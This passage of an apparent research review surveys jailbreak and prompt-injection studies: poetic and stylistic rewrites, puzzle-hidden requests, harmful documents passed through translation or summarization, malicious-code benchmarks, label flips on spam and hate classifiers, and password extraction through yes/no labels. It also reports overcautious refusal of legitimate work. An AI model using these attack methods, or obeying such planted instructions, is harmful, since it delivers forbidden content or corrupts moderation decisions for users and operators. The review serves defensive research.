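Later work by overlapping teams suggests that poetry isn't the only style that works. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful requests in five styles, including theological debate and bureaucratic language, and tested them on 31 models. Plain requests succeeded 3.8% of the time and rewritten ones about 55%. Anthropic's models again had the lowest rate, but it was 16.7%. The rate for OpenAI's models was around 42%, far above their rate for poetry, although the two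 studies used different sets of models.

These prompts also give the model a scholarly task, such as interpreting a text, whose answer contains the forbidden material. Galisai and colleagues say that the prompts therefore exploit competing objectives as well, because the model's tendency to complete the task works against refusing. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) similarly attributes the success of poetry to mismatched generalization and describes attacks through stories as combining both failure modes. Because one attack can exploit both, the failure modes are more useful for explaining how an attack works than for sorting attacks into separate categories.

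### Looking inside a model

Researchers can look for the cause more directly in an open model because they can see its internal calculations. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) examines Qwen3-14B, which gave unsafe answers to 10% of prose requests and 47% of poetic ones.

To find out which features of a poem mattered, the researchers first removed features such as rhyme from poems that had worked and added them to prose requests that the model had refused. Removing rhyme led to refusals in 5 of 30 cases, and adding it produced unsafe answers in 7 of 30. In all seven, however, making the lines rhyme had required replacing an obviously dangerous word with a synonym. When the researchers put the dangerous words back into poems and took them out of prose, the outcomes changed accordingly.

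Much of poetry's apparent effect may therefore come from its vocabulary. Safety training seems to have taught this model to react to certain words, and metaphor is a natural way to avoid them. No single poetic device was necessary, and the researchers attribute the attacks' success to a build-up of irregularities in wording and style.

They then examined attention, the mechanism a model uses to weight earlier tokens differently when it produces a new one. They recorded these weights for the first 50 tokens of each answer and reduced them to 72 numbers, each measuring how strongly one group of the model's layers attended to one type of word, such as figurative or harmful words, during one part of the answer.

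A simple classifier could use the 72 numbers to tell poems from prose almost perfectly. It was much worse, though still better than chance, at predicting whether a request in either form would get an unsafe answer. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes poetry but processes style largely separately from harm. That would fit mismatched generalization, since the model can interpret poetry without connecting it to refusal.

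However, their summary may have discarded the evidence they were looking for. Each layer of Qwen3-14B has 40 attention heads, which calculate their weights separately, but the researchers kept only the highest weight from any head. They also combined 33 of the 40 layers into one group. This could easily lose information carried by a few heads, and 2025 work by Huang and colleagues, which the researchers cite, traced safety behaviour to a small subset of heads.

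Other research they cite links attention to refusal more closely. Hu and colleagues found in 2025 that during a successful jailbreak, the model's attention to the unsafe parts of the prompt declines as it writes. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that computer-generated attack strings can draw attention away from the harmful instruction. Both results suggest that the dangerous part of a request can lose its influence on the output after the model has processed it. But attention weights are disputed evidence because they don't always show which words determined the output.

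These studies describe different mechanisms, and jailbreaks may not all have the same internal cause. A prompt that avoids alarming words could prevent refusal from starting, while one with a distracting string could interrupt refusal after it starts.

### Vassilev's proof

Better training might close any one of these openings once developers know about it. But Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues that no fixed set of rules can close them all. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, bases this argument on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent and sufficiently powerful system of mathematical rules leaves some truths unprovable.

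The main proof assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy sorts prompts into acceptable and prohibited, and blocks the prohibited ones. A checker receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts the proof only if it is valid and the statement is true. The argument has four steps and concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the prohibited prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits."

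1. There are only finitely many programs of $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many prohibited prompts, because one can always lengthen a prohibited prompt by adding harmless text. The statement must therefore be true for some of them.
2. Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for at least one prompt. A program could then search through all prohibited prompts and all possible proofs until it found a confirmed case, and output that prompt.
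3. The search program needs a fixed amount of code plus the number $n$, which takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down. If $n$ is a million and the fixed code takes 10,000 bits, the whole program has about 10,020 bits.
4. A program far shorter than $n$ would then output a prompt that supposedly has no such program. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement for any prompt.

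Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't seem to follow. The unprovable statement is about how far someone could compress a prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without measuring this. A request for a bomb recipe followed by a million random characters is very hard to compress, but a simple search for the word "bomb" would still catch it. The examples in the proof are themselves prompts that the policy already blocks.

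The conclusion also requires the guardrail to be useful, because a filter that blocks every prompt is finite and no attack can get past it. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) include this condition in their preprint *No Perfect Guardrail &amp; No Perfect Guard*, where they ask when a filter on a model's outputs can block everything forbidden and let everything else through.

If the model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can always decide whether a text is forbidden. Such an algorithm could serve as the filter, and any perfect filter would itself be such an algorithm.

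A list of banned phrases meets this requirement, but a ban on all programs that would ever do something harmful doesn't, because no algorithm can predict what every possible program will do from its text. Under such a rule, any filter that blocks all forbidden texts must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

This result depends on outputs of unlimited length. If length is limited, there are only finitely many possible outputs, and a filter could in principle look each one up in a complete table. The same reasoning should apply to prompts, which conflicts with Vassilev's extension of his theorem to systems that accept prompts of limited length. His proof of that extension also counts a case in which the statement is false as satisfying the theorem, although the theorem is about truths that no one can prove. He makes a sounder practical point that limits on prompt length are now so large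 that no organization could test every possible prompt. That point concerns the resources needed for testing, which the theorem does not cover.

Neither proof establishes how many attempts an attacker would need. Amer and colleagues show that even when a perfect filter is impossible, some filter can block every forbidden output and still almost never block an acceptable one in ordinary use. This filter would allow only the acceptable texts on a large finite list that covers nearly everything the model is likely to produce. They don't claim that anyone knows how to build such a filter.

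Averages from ordinary use are also a poor guide to the harm attackers can cause. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of uses comes from attackers, who get a forbidden output with probability $\sigma$ and then cause a loss of at least $\lambda$. The expected loss per use is then at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$. For example, if one use in 1,000 is an attack, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success costs at least $10,000, the expected loss is at least 50 cents per use, however rarely the filter makes mistakes with other users.

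Vassilev acknowledges that his proof doesn't show attackers how to build an attack. In a June 2026 NIST announcement, he recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and planning how to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding an attack cost more than attackers can afford. FAR.AI's estimates show how much that cost can vary between models, even if every model has some weakness.

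### What this implies for a one-label answer

None of these researchers tested a task whose only output is a label, such as classifying a post as "hateful" or "not hateful", so any prediction about such a task is an inference.

The competing-objectives explanation suggests that safety training will do little to prevent a label flip, in which an attacker gets a model to misclassify a text. Writing "not hateful" breaks no safety rule, even when it is wrong. The attacker's instruction conflicts with the developer's, and training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not specifically teach it to follow the developer.

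Prefix injection should be less useful to an attacker who wants forbidden content when the model is supposed to answer with only a label. The attack works by getting the model to start an answer that it will then continue, but after a label there is nothing to continue unless the model first abandons the format.

The short format could also weaken refusals. Requiring one of two words as the answer excludes an apology, much as refusal suppression does. One would therefore expect a model to answer some yes-or-no questions about dangerous subjects it would refuse to discuss at length.

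Mismatched generalization may also cause wrong labels. A hateful post in verse or code may look unlike the hate speech the model learned from, so the model could mislabel it even if the post contains no instruction to do so. A more capable model might decode the post and label it correctly, but it might also decode and follow a hidden instruction that a weaker model would miss.

Research on attention gives a weaker reason to expect labelling tasks to resist jailbreaks. If some jailbreaks work because the model's attention to the harmful request gradually falls as it writes, an answer of one or two tokens leaves little room for that to happen. Attacks that redirect attention from the start could still change the label.

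The result from Amer and colleagues has the clearest implication. When only two outputs are permitted, a perfect filter for the format is easy to build. But a perfect filter for flipped labels would have to determine the correct label every time, which would already make it a perfect classifier.

Even valid labels can reveal forbidden information if an attacker can ask many questions. Suppose a classifier's hidden prompt contains a password of eight lowercase letters, and the attacker can make the label depend on the answer to a yes-or-no question about the password. There are $26^8$ possible passwords, so 38 well-chosen questions would identify the right one. A format check applied to each answer separately would pass all 38. Amer and colleagues' analysis does not cover attacks that combine several permitted outputs.

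## Which tasks most often let forbidden content through?

If a translation app and a summarizer use the same model, one may pass on a harmful document that the other refuses. Rao and colleagues compared four tasks, but mostly by whether the model left its task, which misses cases such as a model translating a bomb manual as instructed. To measure forbidden output, researchers have to give a model the same harmful text with different instructions and judge all the answers by the same test. Two large studies have done this, and translation was the best-protected task in one and the most exposed in the other.

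### The same document, eight instructions

In *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2023) began by collecting documents that a safety-trained model would normally refuse to write. They generated these by attacking two open models, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, with Zou and colleagues' search method and about 500 harmful requests. After removing repetitive and non-English text, they had 6,985 documents.

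They then gave these documents to Llama 2 with ordinary instructions. The model had to summarize the document, translate it into Chinese, answer a question about it, judge its sentiment, assign it a topic, predict the next sentence, or restore capital letters to a lower-case version. As a control, they also sent the documents with no instruction.

The measure was the task process rate, the share of replies that contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. The table shows the rates for Llama 2 7B on four sets of 1,000 documents. The last set comes from BeaverTails, an existing collection of unsafe answers.

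| Task | Varied topics | Most harmful | Least harmful | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 31.6% | 17.4% | 39.0% | 34.4% |
| Restoring capitals | 24.3% | 7.1% | 30.6% | 30.1% |
| Sentiment | 19.2% | 10.5% | 31.4% | 34.9% |
| No instruction | 17.2% | 7.2% | 24.1% | 32.1% |
| Topic | 17.0% | 7.1% | 25.4% | 22.7% |
| Next sentence | 11.3% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 19.2% |
| Question answering | 10.2% | 9.4% | 23.6% | 30.4% |
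| Translation | 10.1% | 2.3% | 19.0% | 7.7% |

Translation has the lowest rate in every column, tied with question answering on varied topics. Summarization has the highest rate in three columns and is half a point behind sentiment in the fourth. The larger Llama 2 13B seems to have behaved similarly. The published results imply that it summarized about 29% of the full collection and translated about 10%.

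A reply without a refusal phrase isn't necessarily harmful. A model that classifies a bomb manual as "Sci/Tech" has processed the document but told the user nothing about bombs. Fu and colleagues therefore also used a separate classifier to score how harmful the outputs were. Summaries, translations and recapitalized texts scored highest because they keep much of the source, and sentiment judgements scored lower. Refusals didn't follow the same pattern. Llama 2 was strict about translation but fairly lenient about restoring capitals, even though that reproduces the entire document in its original language.

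The evidence from a second model, Google's Gemini Pro, is weaker than it first appears. When Fu and colleagues sent 100 documents through one long chat, Gemini summarized 28 and translated only 4, which they present as confirmation of the gap. When they started a new chat for each document, it summarized 42 and translated 39. Most of Gemini's gap therefore came from the chat history, perhaps because early refusals to translate made later ones more likely.

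Chat history can also weaken refusals. Llama 2 translated 2.3% of the most harmful documents when translation was the first request, but 21% when it had already summarized them. An application that accepts several requests in one conversation may therefore be less safe than tests of its individual tasks suggest.

### Nine tasks on newer models

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They had a model without safety training answer harmful questions and kept 1,357 answers that OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool for detecting prohibited content, classified as harmful. The answers covered ten categories, such as hate, self-harm and graphic violence, and averaged about 311 tokens.

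The nine tasks were chosen according to where most of the answer would come from. A translation comes almost entirely from the user's text. An explanation mixes that text with what the model learned in training. For topic writing, the model takes only the subject from the user's text and writes new posts about an invented ethnic group.

The Moderation API then classified each response, so a task's rate is the share of the 1,357 texts that led to a harmful answer. These are the averages for the nine models:

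| Task | Main source of the answer | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | User's text | 51.2% |
| Summarization | User's text | 40.0% |
| Explanation | Both | 35.2% |
| Story writing | Both | 32.5% |
| Polishing | User's text | 31.9% |
| Extension | Both | 26.8% |
| Dissemination | Model's own knowledge | 14.5% |
| Style writing | Model's own knowledge | 9.5% |
| Topic writing | Model's own knowledge | 7.1% |

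Tasks that work on text the user supplies let the most forbidden content through, and tasks that rely on the model's own knowledge let through the least. These are averages, and models differed widely. Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, gave harmful responses in 96% of translations, while only about 4% of Llama 3 8B's responses across all tasks were harmful.

Gemini 3 Pro was an exception to the general pattern. It gave harmful responses in 41% of style-writing tasks, slightly more than in explanation tasks and clearly more than in extension tasks. Chu and colleagues also scored how closely each harmful response followed the user's text, from 1 (not at all) to 5. Gemini's harmful style-writing responses averaged 1.8, so most of the harmful material apparently came from the model.

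The Moderation API agreed with human annotators on about 80% of 600 sampled responses, so a gap of a few points between two tasks could be due to classification errors. The overall agreement rate also doesn't show whether the API was as accurate on the Chinese translations as on the English summaries.

### The disagreement about translation

The two rankings differ partly because the studies counted different things. Suppose a model is given 100 hateful texts and agrees to translate 40 and summarize 40. All 40 translations keep the insults, but 15 of the summaries only report that the author dislikes some group. Fu and colleagues' measure would rank the two tasks equally, while Chu and colleagues' would rank translation well above summarization.

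The models also differ. Fu and colleagues left out Vicuna and two other open models because they processed harmful documents almost every time, whatever the task, while Chu and colleagues included a version of Vicuna in their averages. Both studies tested Llama 2 7B, but on documents from different sources. Fu and colleagues got many of theirs by forcing Llama 2 itself to produce them, so its safety training should have made it especially likely to refuse these documents.

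Merging the two tables into one ranking would therefore be a mistake. Summarization is near the top of both, which suggests it is often exposed. For translation, the later study is more relevant to anyone building an application today because it covers newer models and directly measures how harmful the output is.

### Length, source or neglected training?

Answer length doesn't explain why some text-producing tasks let through more forbidden content than others, though a long answer does have room for more of it than a one-word label. Summaries were harmful more often than extensions of a text (40% against 27%), even though extensions should be longer. In Fu and colleagues' study, restoring capitals and translating both reproduced the whole document, but Llama 2 restored capitals up to four times as often as it translated.

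The source of the harmful material matters more. Chu and colleagues tested this by giving six models two versions of an instruction to write posts about a fictional character. One told the model to use only the supplied text, and the other also allowed it to draw on its own knowledge. Both versions had the same goal and used the same 94 hateful texts.

Restricting the model to the supplied text increased harmful responses by 32 percentage points on GPT-4 Turbo, 23 on Vicuna, 13 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 9 on Gemma. Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave no harmful responses with or without this restriction. Chu and colleagues conclude that models check material from the user less strictly than text they produce from their own knowledge. That seems right for four of the six models, but the Llama results show that a task with harmful input doesn't have to produce harmful output.

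Both research teams attribute models' less strict checking of supplied text to training. Fu and colleagues point out that developers use examples of summarization, translation and many other tasks to teach models to be useful, while safety training concentrates on direct questions. A model may then learn to refuse a question about making a bomb without learning to refuse to summarize or translate a document that already contains the answer.

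Chu and colleagues read 500 examples from a large public dataset used for safety training, and none resembled a translation task with harmful content. They also told models to check whether the supplied text was safe before translating it. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful translations of the hateful texts fell from 100% to 28%, and on the other five models they fell below 5%. The models could evidently recognize most of the harmful texts, but often translated them anyway unless told to check.

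Fu and colleagues also tested the effect of length. They expected long harmful documents to get through more often because they assumed safety training covers mostly short texts. Long documents did get through more often on most tasks, but they also differed from the short ones in content. When Chu and colleagues lengthened the input by repeating the same text, the harmful response rate barely changed on four models. It rose only on Llama 2 and Llama 3, by at most 8 and 21 points respectively, when the input neared the models' maximum length.

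The best test of the training explanation would be to add the missing examples and see whether the gap closes. *Cross-Task Defense* describes such an experiment, in which researchers trained models on harmful documents paired with ordinary language tasks. The models became much better at handling harmful documents, and training on the most easily misused tasks also helped protect the others. But the researchers found a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

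Neglected training therefore looks like the main cause, and the neglect shows when the input contains harmful material. But Fu and colleagues' account doesn't explain why Llama 2 refused translation so much more often than summarization, since both are equally standard training tasks.

### When processing harmful text is legitimate

Chu and colleagues treat a harmful translation as a failure because a conscientious human translator would decline the job. They cite an international translators' association's code of ethics, under which members should refuse material that could harm the public interest. They also mention Mehanna, an American who was convicted of supporting Al Qaeda and had translated extremist texts into English for a website.

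Refusing isn't always the ethical choice. Someone has to translate threats for a court and extremist pamphlets for the police, and content moderators have to read hateful posts to remove them. Fu and colleagues found that Llama 2 assigned a topic to only 17% of the documents on varied subjects in their experiment. They count this as relatively strong safety, but the model would be nearly useless to a company that wanted to sort dangerous documents.

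Chu and colleagues say that excessive refusal didn't arise in their study because their texts were severe violations, not educational discussions of harmful subjects. This answers the objection that a model might wrongly refuse mild texts, but not the objection that some people have legitimate reasons to work with severe ones. A prosecutor, for example, may need a translation of a graphic threat. The model usually can't tell who is asking, and the prosecutor's instruction to translate would be the same as a malicious user's.

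One way to compare tasks is by what the answer gives users that they didn't already have. Someone who asks a model to correct the grammar of a bomb manual already has the manual. Translation adds more, because it can make the text readable to people who don't know the original language. Explaining or extending the manual may add missing steps. The greatest concern is a model that supplies the dangerous knowledge itself.

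By this standard, the task that let the most harmful text through isn't necessarily the most dangerous. Translation had the highest rate in Chu and colleagues' ranking, but the harmful translations stayed very close to their sources. Topic writing had the lowest rate, but each harmful response contained more new material. Neither study measured how much practical help the answers added, so their rates don't show which task would do the most damage if misused.

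### Writing and completing code

For code, the difference between processing and helping is often smaller. If a model completes a partly written virus, the user gets a working tool they didn't have before, even though much of it was in the input.

For RMCBench, published in 2024, Chen and colleagues sent 473 prompts to 11 models, including ChatGPT. The models refused 40% of the requests that described the malicious program in words, but only 12% of those that gave them code to work on, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 collections of malicious coding prompts.

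As with ordinary text, the models refused less often when the user supplied some of the harmful material. But the two groups contained different prompts, and the programs described in words may have been more obviously dangerous, which alone could explain the gap.

RedCode, another benchmark in the review, uses 19 models to test agents, systems that let a model run commands as well as write them. The agents rejected risky instructions written in ordinary language less often than those written in code, possibly because a dangerous command is explicit in code but can be vague in a sentence. They also rejected dangerous operations on the computer's operating system more often than they refused to run code with technical bugs. More capable models wrote more effective harmful software, so two models with the same refusal rate may pose different risks.

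*Smoke and Mirrors* (2025) examined requests that do not state their malicious purpose. These requests succeeded 79% of the time on average when they asked for code written from a description, far more often than openly malicious ones. Models specialized for programming resisted better than general models. The researchers suggest that developers may have given these models extra safety training for this task, which would again point to training rather than something inherent in code.

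Comparing refusal rates from different coding benchmarks is also risky. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) points out that many benchmarks mix requests for working malware with requests for security knowledge. A model that refuses to write malware but explains cryptography could therefore have the same overall refusal rate as one that writes malware but refuses to explain cryptography.

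None of these studies compares coding with translation or summarization on the same harmful material. There seems to be no such comparison for current models, so we can't say whether a coding assistant is more exposed than a translator.

### Puzzles that carry a request

In all the comparisons of ordinary language tasks above, the harmful text was fully visible. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *The TIP of the Iceberg*, studied "Task-in-Prompt" attacks, which hide part of the request in a harmless-looking puzzle. The model has to solve the puzzle to recover the full request. If the attack succeeds, the model then answers with harmful instructions or abuse that weren't in the input.

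The PHRYGE benchmark uses ten kinds of puzzle, including ciphers, riddles and short programs, at three levels of difficulty. It combines each kind and level with four goals, making 120 prompts: instructions for counterfeiting money, instructions for pirating a film, advice on self-harm, and a toxic message. When the researchers asked for the same four things directly, 100 times each, all six models refused every time.

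The table shows the highest success rate listed for each model and goal.

| Model | Counterfeit money | Film piracy | Self-harm | Toxic message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 79% | 79% | 94% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55% | 74% | 59% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Nemo | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

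Each of these figures is the best of up to 60 variants, because Berezin and colleagues also tried every puzzle with and without attributing the answer to another person. Typical rates were much lower. For counterfeit money without that attribution, the average success rate against GPT-4o over the ten puzzles was 36% at the hardest level, 37% at the middle level and 17% at the easiest. The detailed results also list an 80% success rate against GPT-4o for one of these riddles, so the 67% in the table isn't the highest for that model.

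The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B to judge whether each answer contained the prohibited details. It was right in 92 of the 100 cases they checked by hand. It was also one of the models under attack, but the check gives no particular reason to think this biased the results.

Attributing the answer to someone else helped against four models but sometimes backfired against GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. Berezin and colleagues think developers had trained these two models against DAN and similar prompts. Their results on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, are consistent with this for GPT-4o. DAN succeeded only 3% of the time against GPT-4o, no better than a plain request, while the puzzles based on programs succeeded 86% of the time. DAN still did better than any of the puzzles against Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

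Comparing the three difficulty levels may help explain why the puzzles work. At the easiest level, the prompt gives away the solution, so the model can read the dangerous word. This made GPT-4o more cautious but Phi-3.5 mini and Mistral Nemo less so. Without the attribution to another person, Phi's average for counterfeit money rose from 2% at the hardest level to 75% at the easiest, and Mistral's from 43% to 88%.

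For GPT-4o, concealing the word seems to have mattered. Phi and Mistral refused a visible request on its own but complied when it was part of a puzzle. A model's ability to solve the puzzle probably mattered too, as it did with Base64. Berezin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the effect of decoding from that of other cues, and suggest replacing the concealed text with random characters as a control.

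The experiment shows that a developer can't make a general chatbot safe by classifying the requested task as harmless, because the harmful part may appear only while the model is working on the task. It doesn't compare puzzles with translation or other applications, since the user chose the puzzle and the final answer was always free text.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, but this does not ensure that they refuse harmful requests they have to infer. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two versions of a small reasoning model that had received extra safety training. Both refused every harmful request that the text stated outright, but they were less reliable when they had to piece the request together from fragments. The extra training also raised the refusal rate for harmless prompts from 1.6% in the original model to 36%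 and 41% in the two safer versions.

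## How do attacks on classification tasks succeed?

People who attack a classifier usually want a particular decision rather than generated text. A spammer needs a filter to label a message "not spam", and someone posting abuse needs a moderation system to label the post "not hateful". These attacks are label flips, because they replace the correct label with another valid one.

### A spam filter that misses spam

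Suppose an email provider's prompt tells a model to label each incoming message "spam" or "not spam". A spammer might reword a message until the model misreads it, or add a few lines addressed to the model. If either method works, the provider's software receives the valid label "not spam" and delivers the message.

The provider of a spam filter might not notice an attack that almost always works. Suppose the filter handles 10,000 messages a day and labels 92% of them correctly, so it makes about 800 errors. If spammers then add an attack to 100 of their messages, 95 of these get through instead of the usual eight or so. The filter now makes 887 errors, and its accuracy falls from 92% to 91.1%, which could pass for normal daily variation. The 92% and 95% figures are GPT-4's results in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), a study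 of planted instructions.

### Altered words

Some attacks contain no instruction. *DECODINGTRUST* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE, a benchmark of texts altered to cause misclassification. Its makers had used 14 methods to fool older models of the BERT family, then had people check the results. The tasks include judging the sentiment of a sentence and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing or whether one statement follows from another.

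The edits to the input can be tiny. GPT-4 changed its sentiment label when "skilled" replaced "experienced", and in another example a misspelling of "unrelated" changed its answer from "no" to "yes".

With the best of three prompts for each model, GPT-4 labelled 78.41% of the altered texts correctly and GPT-3.5 labelled 67.37%. On the unaltered versions, the same prompts gave 88.32% and 79.14%. The attacks lowered accuracy by about 10 and 12 percentage points, but each model still made more than half as many errors on the unaltered texts as on the altered ones.

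GPT-4's clearest improvement over GPT-3.5 was on some of the human-written texts. On items from ANLI, a collection of inference questions written to fool language models, the attack success rate fell from 61.13% for GPT-3.5 to 36.78% for GPT-4. But one method of rewriting whole sentences succeeded 37.5% of the time against both models.

Unlike a jailbreak, this kind of attack doesn't ask the model to drop its task or break a rule. The model attempts the task and gets it wrong, so its output is neither off-task nor forbidden. With the prompts above, GPT-4 answered outside the permitted labels in only 0.34% of cases, and GPT-3.5 in 2.12%. Checking for valid labels would have caught less than 2% of GPT-4's errors. Rao and colleagues' property tests also miss valid but incorrect labels, so the low success rate they reported for classification and translation doesn't show that gpt-3.5-turbo's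 labels were right.

Stronger attacks reduced accuracy much more. Wang and colleagues used software to find word changes that fooled Alpaca, a small open model, and then tried the altered texts on the GPT models. Accuracy fell to 55.64% for GPT-4 and 49.23% for GPT-3.5. When deciding whether two questions meant the same thing, GPT-4 dropped from 92% on the original benchmark to 23%, far below what guessing would give. The attackers didn't need access to GPT-4 to find these texts. However, some of the apparent errors may be correct answers, because swapping a word can change what a question means.

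Changes of style also affected the labels. When the researchers used software to rewrite film-review sentences as romantic poetry, GPT-3.5's accuracy at judging sentiment fell from 89% to 69%, and GPT-4's from 94% to 86%. This fits the prediction that mismatched generalization would cause wrong labels as well as unsafe answers. But the rewriting may also have made the sentiment less clear, which could explain part of the drop.

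### Planted instructions

Liu and colleagues studied the spammer's other method, adding instructions to the text. They used seven tasks, five of them classification tasks. Each served both as the target task, which the developer set, and as the injected task, which the attacker wanted done instead. They tested the resulting 49 combinations on ten models, with 100 pairs of texts each.

In the notation of the earlier translator example, the model receives the developer's prompt $p$ followed by the malicious input $x_m$. This input contains some ordinary text, an injected instruction $p'$ and a second text $x'$ for that instruction to work on. If $y'$ is the correct answer to the injected task, then

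$$\text{success value} = \text{average of } S\big(M(p.x_m),\, y'\big)$$

For labels, the score $S$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. For summaries and grammar corrections, it measures overlap with a reference text, so even a good answer may score well below 1. An average success value of 0.62 therefore doesn't mean that 62% of attacks worked. The researchers also calculated a matching rate, which replaces $y'$ with the answer the model gives when asked directly to do the injected task. This accounts for models that are bad at that task.

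The table shows the results of their strongest attack, averaged over all ten models and all seven injected tasks.

| Target task | Answer | Success value | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate sentences | Label | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Inference | Label | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Sentiment | Label | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Hate detection | Label | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Spam detection | Label | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Summarization | Text | 0.62 | 0.80 |
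| Grammar correction | Text | 0.59 | 0.76 |

Classification tasks resist these attacks no better than the other target tasks. The comparison is fair because every target task faced the same seven injected tasks on the same models. However, it mostly measures whether the model abandons its assigned task. A spam filter that starts summarizing has clearly failed, but its developer can easily see that something is wrong.

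Only combinations with the same target and injected task are relevant to label flips. To test the spam filter, Liu and colleagues always used a real spam message as the ordinary text and a harmless message as the second text. The attack succeeded if the model answered "not spam". This happened 95% of the time on GPT-4, 90% on Google's PaLM 2 and 72% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 4% on Llama 2 13B and never on Llama 2 7B.

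The matching rates suggest that the two Llama results may not be evidence of strong resistance. Llama 2 7B never answered "not spam" under attack, yet 66% of its answers matched those it gave when it saw only the harmless messages. It seems to have called about two thirds of harmless messages spam even without an attack, which would make it a poor spam filter. If so, the experiment can't show whether the model ignored the injected instruction or followed it and then misjudged the harmless message.

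The same test on hate detection most closely resembles an attack on a moderation system. The ten models labelled between 26% and 79% of hateful messages as not hateful, with GPT-4 at 72%. GPT-4 would have missed some of these messages without the attack, because it labelled only 79% of ordinary messages correctly on this task.

Across all tasks, larger models tended to be easier to attack, with a correlation of 0.63 between size and success value. The researchers suspect this is because larger models follow instructions better, including the attacker's. Ten models are too few to separate the effect of size from the effect of differences in training.

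### A change in the rules

An attacker who can alter the developer's instructions, known as the system prompt, can do even more. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 descriptions of 200 immoral actions and asked whether each was wrong. GPT-4 normally labelled 4% of them not wrong. The researchers then added a sentence to both the system prompt and the user's message, encouraging the model to treat wrongdoing as acceptable. Two versions of this sentence each raised GPT-4's error rate to 100%, but they raised GPT-3.5's much less, from 6% to 20% and 8.5%.

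They attribute the difference to GPT-4 following instructions more precisely. That seems likely, but it makes the result harder to interpret. A game designer might reasonably tell a model that every action in the game is acceptable, and the model would then be correct to answer "not wrong". The 100% result shows that GPT-4's labels depended on the standard in its prompt, but not that the model could no longer recognize wrongdoing.

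Wang and colleagues call these sentences jailbreaking prompts. The term would fit a broad definition based on the developer's intentions, but hardly one based on forbidden output, since the model still answers with one of two permitted labels. The experiment also assumes a more powerful attacker than the spammer, who controls only the message.

### Are models worse at judging than at answering?

Companies also use language models to decide whether other text is safe. In *SG-Bench*, Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024) compared how well models do this with how safely they answer requests. They sent 1,442 harmful requests to 13 models, first plainly and then with six kinds of jailbreak. They also turned the same requests into two classification tests. In one, the model chose between a harmful answer and a refusal. In the other, it labeled a single answer "safe" or "unsafe".

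The table shows failure rates for seven of the models.

| Model | Plain request | Jailbreak | Choosing an answer | Labelling an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 0.02% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 15.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 23.6% | 20.5% | 10.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.7% | 47.1% | 15.4% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.1% | 7.4% | 66.1% | 43.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.4% | 8.5% | 31.6% | 32.3% |
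| ChatGLM3 6B | 1.4% | 35.5% | 9.4% | 50.1% |

All 13 models failed more often at labelling than at answering plain requests, but only seven failed more often at labelling than at answering under jailbreak. So the conclusion that models judge less safely than they generate depends on whether generation is tested with plain requests or with jailbreaks.

The failure rates for classifying and for answering requests aren't directly comparable either. A model that refuses everything would have a failure rate of zero when answering requests, while one that guesses between two labels would fail half the time. Refusing to classify also counts as a failure. Llama 2 13B failed to choose the safer answer 31.6% of the time, and in nearly half of those cases it gave no usable choice. Giving no usable choice is a nuisance for a moderation system, but it's different from calling a harmful answer safe.

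Adding three worked examples to the prompt reduced labelling errors for ten of the 13 models. Mistral's error rate fell from 40% to 17%. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first usually increased errors, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's error rate doubled to 22%. Mou and colleagues suggest that harmful material in the explanation may bias the final answer.

None of the classification tests included an attack on the judging model. They measured how often these models misjudged ordinary examples, and an attack would add more errors. These errors can be large. When four models judged the same set of ChatGPT's answers, the share they called harmful ranged from 15% to 39%, although all four ranked the six tested models in the same order.

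An attack on a model acting as a judge also flips a label. When Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade jailbreaks, the jailbreaks sometimes worked on GPT-4 itself. An attacker would have a stronger motive to target a moderation system, because its verdict decides whether a post appears.

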